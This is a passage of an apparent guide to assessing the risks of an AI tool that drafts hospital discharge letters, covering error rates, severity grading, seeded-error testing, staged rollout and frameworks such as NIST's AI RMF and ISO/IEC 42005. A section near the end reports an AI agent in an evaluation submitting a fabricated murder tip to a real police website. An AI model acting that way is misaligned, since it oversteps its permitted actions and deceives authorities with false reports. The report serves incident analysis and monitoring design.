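In this invented table, a disabling omission always ranks above spelling errors, however many there are. Someone still has to choose the boundaries between ratings, but everyone can see and dispute that choice.

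Severity-first rules are most useful when the average results look good. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork. In one, the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of 11 summaries sampled for safety contained an error that a therapist needed to check. Wang and Wang propose stop rules that apply regardless of the average benefit. For example, a serious uncorrected error would suspend the tool until someone had investigated it. Failing their separate progression criteria would block expansion to more wards but wouldn't end a safe pilot. Each rule needs a denominator, a time window and a person with the authority to act. They describe the scheme as unvalidated, but the hospital loses little by adopting it, since a false stop means some extra typing.

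### Counting the letters that get through

Multiplication is fine when the numbers are real quantities. The hospital can estimate how many letters with an omitted medicine change get past both the signing doctor and the pharmacist who dispenses the tablets:

letters × omission rate × share the doctor misses × share the pharmacist misses.

| Step (all figures invented) | Doctor catches 80% | Doctor catches 40% |
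|---|---|---|
| Letters a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Drafts that omit a medicine change (0.5%) | 50 | 50 |
| Omissions left after the doctor signs | 10 | 30 |
| Omissions left after the pharmacist, who catches half | 5 | 15 |

The second column shows what could happen if doctors came to rely on the tool. They would miss three times as many of the model's mistakes. A test of the model alone would not detect this, because the model makes the same number of mistakes as before.

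Five uncaught omissions will cause fewer than five injuries, because some of the patients will know about the change and some of the medicines will do little harm. To estimate injuries, the hospital would need to know what fraction of uncaught omissions lead to injury for each type of medicine, and it probably doesn't have that data.

The calculation also assumes that every letter goes through both checks, but a patient who still has the old tablets at home won't visit the pharmacist. It assumes too that the checks are independent, so that the pharmacist is just as likely to catch an omission the doctor missed as any other. Suppose the pharmacist would notice 25 of the 50 omissions, but the doctor has already corrected all 25 because they are the obvious ones. The pharmacist then catches nothing new, and 10 omissions remain instead of 5. If the doctor catches only 40%, and the pharmacist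 would have noticed all of those too, 25 remain instead of 15.

The omission rate is also uncertain. If the hospital got 0.5% by finding 5 omissions in 1,000 letters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%. At the better catch rate, that means 2 to 12 uncaught omissions a month. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 5, and it would lead to much the same decision.

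Some patients can face a higher risk than the average, because model errors aren't random. If all 50 omissions fall among the 1,000 patients with the most medicines, the error rate is 5% for those patients and zero for everyone else. After both checks, 1 in 200 of the patients with the most medicines gets a letter with an uncaught omission, compared with an average of 1 in 2,000 across all patients. Their letters are also the hardest to check, so the doctor's 80% catch rate may be too high for this group.

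The catch rate is the least certain figure in the table. *From authoring to editing*, on how trainee doctors should use AI documentation, notes that the safety case depends on reviewers being competent and actually doing the review, and that published studies measure neither. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from it removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. This is limited evidence, since it covers only one error and six doctors, and omissions are harder to catch than inventions, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) also argues. The hospital should measure its own catch rate and, until then, show the result for several possible rates.

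### Severity grades from real notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the severity of errors in notes drafted by software that listens to appointments. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at a Californian health system used the software. They checked 356 of the 7,545 drafts and graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Errors graded 4 include an instruction the doctor hadn't given, to take aspirin for ankle pain. One graded 5 was an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

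| Type of error | Notes affected | Graded 1–3 | Graded 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Real information included wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error graded 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common error, but a larger share of hallucinations were serious, so ranking error types by frequency alone would give the wrong order.

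The same study shows how a combined score can hide serious errors. Taylor and colleagues gave each note up to one point for each type of error, subtracting 0.2 for every level of severity. A note with one error of the worst grade therefore scores 3 out of 4, the same as a note with two errors graded 2 and one graded 1. Although 19 notes contained a serious error, only 11 scored below 3, and the median score was a perfect 4.

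Using 5.3% in the hospital's calculation would be a mistake because the figure covers every type of error and comes from clinic notes that 2024 software drafted from conversations. Volunteer doctors graded their own notes, using their own judgement of what counted as a 4.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, shows how much the grading matters. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, then had AI models search the 565 resulting notes for errors and try to refute each error they found. They found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the notes, and graded 476 of 617 failures (77%) as critical, meaning likely to affect safety or treatment. In California, 16% of errors were graded 4 or 5. But Fox and colleagues had already filtered out errors that looked unimportant, and their "critical" isn't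 equivalent to a grade of 4.

They also measured how much their results depended on their method. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in a sample contained a confirmed failure, depending on the standard they gave the reviewing models. Severity ratings varied too. Of 44 cases where a product turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into a calendar date, the reviewing models rated 2 as highly important, while 12 got the top grade under a written clinical rubric. A doctor who regraded 20 failures without seeing the rubric's grades gave 16 the same grade and 4 a higher one. A second doctor, who graded other failures, tended to grade lower than the rubric. The grades can still be useful, but a hospital can't compare two suppliers' error rates unless the same people counted both in the same way.

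### Compared with what happens now

An AI system's error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors err unaided. The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), from the US think tank the Council on Criminal Justice, includes this kind of comparison in its method for police, courts and prisons. It starts with six questions about uses that an agency should prohibit, such as a system that decides on detention with no possibility of substantial human review. A "yes" to any of them rules the system out unless the agency can document that it has removed the problem. Eight further questions cover matters such as surveillance, sensitive data and wrongful detention, and a single "yes" normally makes the risk substantial. The agency then judges the benefit and looks up the result for that combination of risk and benefit.

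| | Substantial benefit | Low benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Proceed only with enhanced safeguards | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Deploy with standard safeguards | Weigh the costs and benefits first |

Before they classify a system, agencies use the Council on Criminal Justice's *Sector Context Guidance* to record how people make the decision now, including its outcomes, error rates and safeguards. They then ask whether AI adds to the risk or reduces it, and record their reasons.

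The method has no scores to multiply, and good answers to seven questions can't cancel a bad answer to the eighth. But it is too coarse to rank harms within one system. The discharge tool processes sensitive personal data, so it would be a substantial risk whether 5 omissions got through each month or 500. The method helps a hospital decide whether to use a tool and how much protection to require, but the team still needs the omission counts to decide what to fix.

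Comparing the AI with current practice is the most valuable part, and the evidence is mixed. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared AI summaries with doctors' summaries for 100 hospital stays. Individual errors had almost the same average potential for harm, 1.35 for the AI and 1.34 for the doctors, but whole AI summaries scored higher, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Reviewers liked both equally. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which covered ward-round records for poisoning patients, GPT-5.1 left out an average of 1.45 items per record and doctors 0.68, though doctors made things up about as often as the models. But in the emergency-department study, when a draft left something out, 58% of the notes doctors wrote by hand had left out the same thing.

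A tool can also improve on current practice overall but make things worse for some patients. Suppose, again with invented figures, that before the hospital bought the tool, doctors left a medicine change out of 80 letters a month and pharmacists caught half, leaving 40. With the tool, 5 remain, or 15 if doctors check less carefully, but all of them affect the 1,000 patients with the most medicines. If the old omissions were spread evenly across patients, only 4 of the 40 affected that group. The comparison should therefore cover each group separately, and the hospital might then decide to use the tool only for patients on a few medicines.

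### Biased estimates, and indicators to replace them

When nobody has counted how often a harm occurs, people have to estimate, and they tend to estimate low. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) summarises the psychological research on how such estimates go wrong. Optimism leads teams to underrate the chance of failure. People also stay close to the first number they hear, so if the supplier says that 0.1% of drafts omit a medicine change, later guesses will be near 0.1%. They give too much weight to recent or vivid incidents. Organisations make these errors worse, because a high rating can delay a launch and the raters often want to launch.

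One remedy for subjective ratings is to replace judgement with 64 factors that someone can observe or document. For example, the team asks whether anyone has tested for bias, what the results were and how often biased results have occurred before, instead of asking how likely one is. *RAI Risk Assessment*, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, also names subjective rating as a drawback of AI risk assessments and calls for concrete measurements.

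Collecting such facts is worthwhile. For the discharge tool they would include the median checking time and the number of patients on ten or more medicines. But Murphy and Matthews then turn the facts back into scores. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor raises a rating by one point from a starting value of 1, and the team calculates

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5),

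with every rating from 1 to 5. A scenario with likelihood 3, the worst possible impact and good controls (4) scores 3 × 5 × 0.2 = 3. A much milder one, with likelihood 2, impact 2 and weak controls (1), scores 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 and ranks above it. Give the controls a 5 and the risk is zero, even if the harm is death. Counting factors is also an odd way to measure severity, since a harm can be fatal for one simple reason. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the framework improves outcomes.

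The hospital should keep the indicators and drop the formula. For the estimates it can't avoid, each rater could write down a range before hearing anyone else's, including the supplier's. The group should then spend its time on the widest disagreements. If the family doctor says 20 a month and the ward manager says 1, one of them probably knows something the other doesn't. The hospital should keep the estimates and compare them with what happens, to learn whose estimates to trust.

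### A multiplier for socio-technical alignment

In December 2025, Flehmig and colleagues proposed a multiplier of up to 2 for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. It depends on whether the system makes its limits clear (technical), whether operators are competent and trust the system appropriately (human), and whether the training and safety culture are good (organisational).

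As an example, Flehmig and colleagues compare two designs of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI model warns operators if leaking gas is about to reach a flammable concentration. The first design has few safeguards, and the second adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. A conventional analysis would normally rate the second design as less risky. They argue that the additions could also confuse operators, require more skill and produce conflicting advice, so risk might rise. This is a good warning about safeguards in general, but they don't calculate the multiplier for either design or specify how to combine its three parts, and they say the case isn't a formal validation.

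The multiplier doesn't improve the rating, as the discharge letters show. Uncaught omissions triple from 5 to 15 when doctors start to rely on the tool, but the multiplier's scale stops at 2. The multiplier would also apply to every scenario, including the patient who can't understand a correct letter and isn't affected by how carefully the doctor checks for omissions. If the team has already put the lower catch rate into its count, multiplying again counts the same problem twice. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the ordinary risk expression can include social factors, but worry that people will overlook them. The multiplier's three parts are decent prompts for considering those factors, but the answers belong in the catch rates and scenarios they affect.

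### When to leave the number out

Some boxes in the table should stay without a number. Nobody at the hospital knows how often a violent partner opens a discharge letter, and readers would mistake a made-up "1 in 50,000" for a real estimate. The hospital doesn't need the figure to justify asking patients where to send the letter, since the harm is severe and asking takes little effort. A deliberate attack, such as someone falsifying the medicine list, has no stable rate to estimate, because its likelihood depends on what a person decides to do and may change once the attacker finds a way in.

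If the team finds no errors, it should record how thoroughly it looked. After 300 letters without a critical error, it can write "fewer than 1 in 100" but not "0". It should leave out a supplier's error rate if the supplier won't explain who counted the errors and by what standard. The team shouldn't give a likelihood score to anything the hospital has decided not to accept at any frequency, such as letters going out without a doctor's review, because someone could then argue that the number is small enough.

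A harm with an empty box may be overlooked, because a spreadsheet sorted by risk will usually put the blanks at the bottom. The hospital should write "unknown" in the box and keep severe harms with unknown likelihood at the top of the list, each with a deadline and the name of the person who will find out how likely it is.

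## Test the predicted harms with real users and in operation

To find out how often the "unknown" harms occur and whether the estimates for the others are right, the hospital turns each scenario into a prediction that a test could contradict. For example, "doctors may miss omissions" is too vague to contradict, so the team could instead predict that "doctors correct at least 80% of drafts that leave out a medicine change, even at the end of a shift". The team should write down the prediction and the criterion for judging it before anyone sees a result.

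Most scenarios need more than one kind of test. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels. Capability evaluation examines the system by itself, for example how often it states something false. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe its false statements. Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on institutions, society, the economy and the environment, such as a loss of trust in the news. The table applies these levels to the discharge tool, with invented figures.

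| Prediction | Level | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool omits a medicine change from at most 0.5% of drafts | Capability | Run it on 3,000 past hospital stays and compare the drafts with the pharmacy record | Whether doctors notice the omissions |
| Doctors correct at least 80% of those omissions | Human interaction | Give doctors drafts that contain known errors | What happens to patients when doctors miss one |
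| Patients can tell which tablets to stop | Human interaction | Ask patients to read a letter and sort packets into "take" and "stop" | Whether they do the same at home |
| Family practices still act on urgent requests within two days | Systemic impact | Compare response times before and after wards adopt the tool | Whether the tool caused any change |

Capability tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so they should come first. If a tool omits blood thinners from one draft in five, the hospital can reject it without a trial with doctors, but a good result isn't enough to approve a tool. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes capability tests as early indicators of harm that aren't sufficient evidence of it. Tests with people can also show that a system works worse for some groups of users. Systemic effects may appear only at scale, so the hospital can't find out from 30 test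 letters whether a family practice will cope with thousands.

### The Oxford trial of chatbots for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from the University of Oxford, shows how far results can differ between the first two levels. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had a medical problem at home. Each person read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

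Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those decisions, listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their list.

The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+, which can search the internet. The other 301 formed a control group and used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each group provided 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

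| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. In all three groups of users, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group gave the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 33% and 47%.

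Information was lost both from users to models and from models to users. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that the first message left out important details in 16 of them. The person added those details later in only seven of the 16. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

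Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

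The participants weren't ill, so the trial can't show how people behave when they are frightened or in pain. The scenarios covered common conditions, and a search engine may be less useful for rare ones. The models are also old, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether the people using them would do better too. A model that asks where the pain is and when it started could prevent some of these failures, so nobody should apply the trial's percentages to a current chatbot. But before a company claims that its newer model has solved the problem, it should test the model with people, because exam scores and simulated patients did not correctly predict how people would do in this trial.

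### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US standards agency NIST has tried combining several kinds of test in one evaluation, called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around someone's diet, or help plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for serious risks. A plot spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

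The pilot tested applications in three ways. In model testing, NIST sent each one a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, for instance by getting it to recommend an ingredient the user was allergic to. In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life and then filled in a questionnaire. These differ from Weidinger and colleagues' three levels, because red teaming and field testing both involve people using the application and neither measures systemic impact.

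Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations from the tests. In 111 of the 741 judgements in an initial count, they couldn't decide whether an application had broken a rule.

NIST combined the labels and questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, with 10 the riskiest. It used a measurement tree, in which each score summarises the ones below it. *Branching Out* (2025) defines this method formally, and the NIST report gives three examples.

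| | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. Each red-teaming and field-testing score is the average of the annotators' score and the testers' score. For the television application's field test, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the testers' was 5.00, which gives 4.29.

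Using the worst result is sensible because it prevents a good field test from cancelling out a bad red-teaming exercise. But averages lower in the tree can still hide problems. For example, the meal planner's 6.30 in model testing includes a 9.00 on one risk question. The tree is most useful when people look at the separate scores as well as the total.

NIST warns that comparing the three applications isn't meaningful, since each did a different task. Comparing different tests of the same application is more informative. The meal planner looked much riskier with fixed prompts than with people, perhaps because the eight prompts were demanding. One asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". The television application looked safer with fixed prompts than with people, but that test had only three prompts.

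The television field testers reported no spoilers, yet the annotators gave the application a risk score of 3.26 for breaking its rules. The annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, which may explain the difference. Testers who hadn't seen the series may also not have recognised spoilers, just as patients have difficulty recognising omissions in a discharge letter.

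The pilot shows that an evaluator can collect and combine these kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show that the scores predict harm. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, ARIA isn't designed for operational, oversight or certification purposes. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

### Choosing what to test in Singapore

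Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested applications that organisations were already using or about to launch. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, started the pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a bank's chatbot and a tool that summarises medical reports. Twelve of the applications were for internal users, and 12 had a person checking or acting on the output.

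Deciding what to test was hard. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, the regulations for their use, and harmful content. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. They mostly built test sets for their own application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual cases. According to the foundation's report, nobody had the right test data ready.

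The report also recommends testing both the intermediate steps and the final output. For the discharge tool, that would mean checking the medicine list the model received as well as the draft it wrote.

The pilot made progress by testing whole applications rather than just models. However, the AI Verify Foundation's ground rules limited it to technical testing, so it was a poor way to find out how well the people in those 12 applications caught mistakes. The executive summary also omits how often the applications failed and whether the tests found problems that later occurred in use. The work continues in a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which launched in July 2025, according to the OECD.

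### Seeding errors into discharge summaries

The hospital's least certain figure is the share of omissions that doctors catch before they sign. It can measure this by seeding, which means putting known errors into drafts and counting how many remain after doctors have reviewed them. (The details and figures of this test are invented.)

A pharmacist prepares 50 drafts about fictional patients, with notes and a pharmacy record for each. Ten drafts leave out a medicine change. Another five contain different mistakes, such as an invented diagnosis, so that doctors don't learn to check only the medicines. The other 35 have no known errors, and the team uses them to count how often doctors "correct" something that was right. The pharmacist should copy the kinds of mistakes the tool makes, because crude ones would be too easy to spot.

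Before the tool's release, 32 doctors review the drafts. Half have four minutes per draft in a quiet room. The rest have two minutes per draft at the end of a shift, with a phone that keeps ringing. Six months after the release, another 32 doctors who have been using the tool take the same test. The team draws both groups at random from the same wards at the start, because comparing experienced users with new ones might just compare senior doctors with junior ones. Nobody takes the test twice, so nobody remembers the errors.

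The number of doctors depends on how small a change the hospital wants to detect. For a comparison of two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of seeded omissions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 80% to 60%, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4, which rounds up to 79.

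This formula treats every draft as independent, but ten drafts reviewed by one doctor provide less information than ten drafts reviewed by ten doctors. The team therefore multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of seeded omissions per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's results are. With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9.

| Fall in the catch rate | Omissions per group if independent | Omissions per group after the adjustment | Doctors per group |
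|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 291 | 553 | 56 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 | 151 | 16 |
| 80% to 40% | 20 | 38 | 4 |

Sixteen doctors per group is a reasonable choice. If the catch rate fell to 60%, the omissions left in signed letters would double from 10 to 20 a month, so the hospital would want to know. Each round would take about 80 hours of doctors' time. Four doctors might be enough to detect a collapse to 40%, but one unusual doctor could distort the result. Even with 16, if the measured catch rate were 80%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 89%.

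Doctors will probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than in real use. Three in ten test drafts contain an error, while only one in 200 real drafts omits a medicine change, and people look harder when they keep finding errors. The hospital should treat the result as an optimistic estimate and put more trust in the differences between groups. If rushed doctors catch far fewer errors than unhurried ones, limiting the number of letters per shift is worthwhile.

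The hospital should run the test on a separate copy of the record system that has no connection to the post, the pharmacy or family practices. Putting errors in live letters would be more realistic, but a single software fault could then send a patient the wrong instructions. Before the first session, someone outside the team should try to send a letter from the copy to confirm that it can't be done. Every test draft should carry a code and a visible warning, and the team should account for every draft before deleting them. Doctors should know that some drafts contain errors and agree to take part. Their managers shouldn't see individual scores, because doctors who think they are being graded won't review letters the way they normally do.

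Once the tool is live, the hospital can study its real mistakes without adding any. Ordinary code can compare each original draft with the signed letter and the pharmacy record to find which omissions the doctor corrected. At the predicted rate, there would be about 50 omissions a month to study. If the hospital already has a check that blocks signing when the medicine lists differ, it should record what the doctor had changed before the warning appeared. This method works for medicines but not for unclear sentences or invented diagnoses, so the hospital still needs the seeded test and conversations with patients.

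### Releasing the tool in stages

The hospital can begin with a shadow period, in which the tool drafts letters that nobody uses while doctors write their own. This reveals problems with real records, such as a medicine list that arrives late, without exposing patients to them. One ward could then start using the drafts, followed by a few more and eventually the whole hospital. If the wards start in random order, those still waiting provide a fair comparison. Each stage needs a criterion for moving on and a way to go back, so doctors must still be able to write a letter without the tool.

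A pilot on one ward won't show that serious harm is rare, even if no patient is harmed. Suppose the tool causes 2 bleeds per 10,000 letters and the ward sends 500. The expected number of bleeds is 0.1, so there is about a 90% chance that none will occur. Even over a month of letters from the whole hospital, the chance of seeing no bleeds is about 14%.

The hospital should instead rely on events that happen more often and come before the harm. It could count omissions in signed letters and continue the QA team's phone calls to patients about their tablets. It should still track bleeds and returns to hospital, because fewer omissions might not lead to fewer injuries. However, these figures will take much longer to show a change.

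People outside the hospital also need an easy way to report problems. Every letter could give a staffed phone number, and family practices could have a reply button that both the clerk and the doctor can use. The complaint form should record whether the tool drafted the letter, or nobody will be able to link complaints to the tool. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, which is another reason to keep phoning patients.

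Some changes should prompt a new assessment even if nobody complains:

| Trigger (invented) | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its instructions | Repeat the capability tests before any ward gets the new version |
| Median checking time on a ward falls by a third | Run a seeded-error test there |
| The hospital changes how it copies the medicine list | Check 200 drafts against the live pharmacy record |
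| The supplier wants the tool to send messages or order tests | Start again from the description of the system |

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

The number of people a fault affects depends partly on how long it takes someone to notice. Suppose an update makes the tool put another patient's test result into one draft in 200. A reviewer who reads 50 random drafts a week has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of seeing at least one of these errors in any week. Finding the first one will take four and a half weeks on average, and by then the tool will have produced about 50. Reading 500 drafts a week would cut the average to just over a week. Code that compares the patient number on each result with the one on the letter could catch the first error before anyone signs the letter.

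The hospital should therefore set a target for detection time, as it does for error rates. It can test whether it meets the target by placing a fault in the separate copy of the system and timing how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm. The timing should continue until someone has warned the people affected, because an alarm can go unread.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Detection time matters even more for an AI agent, which can act without waiting for a person. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a form for tips.

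The model wrote that it might "have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

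A reviewer who saw the tip in a test log might have taken it for a plausible example of a completed form, with nothing worse than an invented detail. It became a false report to the police only because the model could press "submit" on a real website. In the hospital, a doctor still reviews each draft and can catch an error before it is used. If the tool could order blood tests or message a family practice by itself, its output would take effect immediately, and a later review could only limit the damage.

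The police found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam, and said that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, but the tip was stopped by a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. If it had got through, detectives could have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

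Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October in its report and says it shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and they had reason to, because for more than 11 weeks they had a false statement in their records and no way of knowing that an AI model had written it.

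Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that, when tested, blocked all the cases in its report. That is a reasonable start, but new cases will be harder to block. A list of forbidden actions will always leave something out, as the original instructions did, so it is safer for a test to allow only a few named actions and use copies of websites instead of real ones. An agent that must work on live systems needs a log of every action that affects someone outside, and a person who checks the log the same day.

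The nine or ten days between discovery and notification were also avoidable. The police didn't need to know why the model had sent the tip before disregarding it. Similarly, if the hospital finds it has sent a patient the wrong instructions, it should phone the patient at once and work out the cause afterwards.

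## Choose a formal framework and meet the legal requirements

By now the hospital has a description of the tool in use, a list of harms, ratings and test results. Its board, its funders or a regulator may want these in a recognised form, which several frameworks provide. The frameworks mostly cover what an organisation should consider and record. None of those below prescribes a technique for finding hazards, such as FMEA or STPA, so a hospital that only filled in the headings could still miss the risk that a clerk updates prescriptions before the family doctor has read the letter.

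### NIST's Map and Measure functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector and use of AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities for the whole organisation, and the other three functions apply to a particular system.

The *Map* chapter of NIST's playbook covers the system's context. The team documents the system's purpose, users and setting, the relevant laws, and the possible effects on people. It also considers whether something other than AI would do the job better. For the hospital, that might be a pharmacist who writes the medicine section by hand. The chapter also suggests examining how a change in the model affects later decisions, such as how many job candidates get an interview.

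NIST largely leaves it to the organisation to define severity. The organisation sets its own levels (from "negligible" to "critical", for example) and a maximum risk above which it won't use the system. It may also decide not to go ahead if mapping the risks is too difficult, which is a useful option for a hospital whose supplier won't explain how the tool works. But the hospital then decides how much risk is tolerable when its patients would suffer the harm. NIST does suggest using the sector's existing rules where there are any.

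For the Measure function, the team starts with the most significant risks and chooses how to measure them. NIST also recommends recording which risks the team won't measure and why, and which metrics it considered but didn't use. This is probably the most valuable part of the record. For example, a hospital that judged its drafts by how little doctors edit them would have to write down why it decided against phoning patients.

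The advice on consultation is weaker. Teams should consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates more risk can consult fewer people.

The framework is also changing. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current Map chapter recommends documenting the demographic diversity of the team, and the revision may remove that recommendation. A hospital that cites the framework should keep a copy of the version it used. It should also look at the July 2024 generative AI profile, which suggests further actions for tools like this one and is listed on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

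### ISO/IEC 42005 and its relation to risk management

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42005, is guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. One of its two main parts covers how to run the assessment: when to assess, who is responsible, which uses need extra scrutiny, who approves the result and how to monitor it afterwards. The other covers what to record: the system, its data and models, the place of use, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and the measures taken.

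Some of the headings prompt good questions. The one on geographical area and languages of use might remind the hospital to consider patients who read little English. Another covers failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. One annex gives a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and another gives a template. The table of contents lists no technique for tracing a failure to a harm.

According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, assessors should consult people whom the system affects directly or indirectly, including vulnerable groups. They should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact, using scales the organisation sets. They should reassess when the intended use, the users, the operating environment or the law changes. CMS calls several of these steps requirements, but the standard only gives guidance, and organisations can't be certified against it. (They can be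 certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems for AI.)

ISO/IEC 23894 is the companion standard on risk management. It covers risk to an organisation and its objectives, whereas an impact assessment covers effects on individuals and society. The organisation uses the results of the impact assessment in its wider risk assessment. For the omitted blood thinner, the impact assessment would describe the patient's bleed and who is most at risk of one. The risk assessment would add the cost of treatment, a possible lawsuit and the damage to the hospital's reputation.

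Keeping the risk register separate from the impact assessment matters because the same harm can rank differently in each. A patient who misreads a letter and takes the wrong tablets for a month may never complain, so the hospital loses nothing. A risk register organised around the hospital's objectives could put that harm near the bottom, while an impact assessment should put it near the top.

### HUDERIA's treatment of severity

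The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) helps public bodies and companies assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA accompanies the Council of Europe's treaty on AI but has no legal force. Countries that join the treaty must meet the treaty's baseline for managing risk, but they can use HUDERIA or another method to do so.

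HUDERIA has four elements, which users can reorder or adopt in part:

- In the context-based risk analysis, the team describes the system and looks for risk factors in its application, design and deployment. It then maps possible impacts and decides how much further work they justify.
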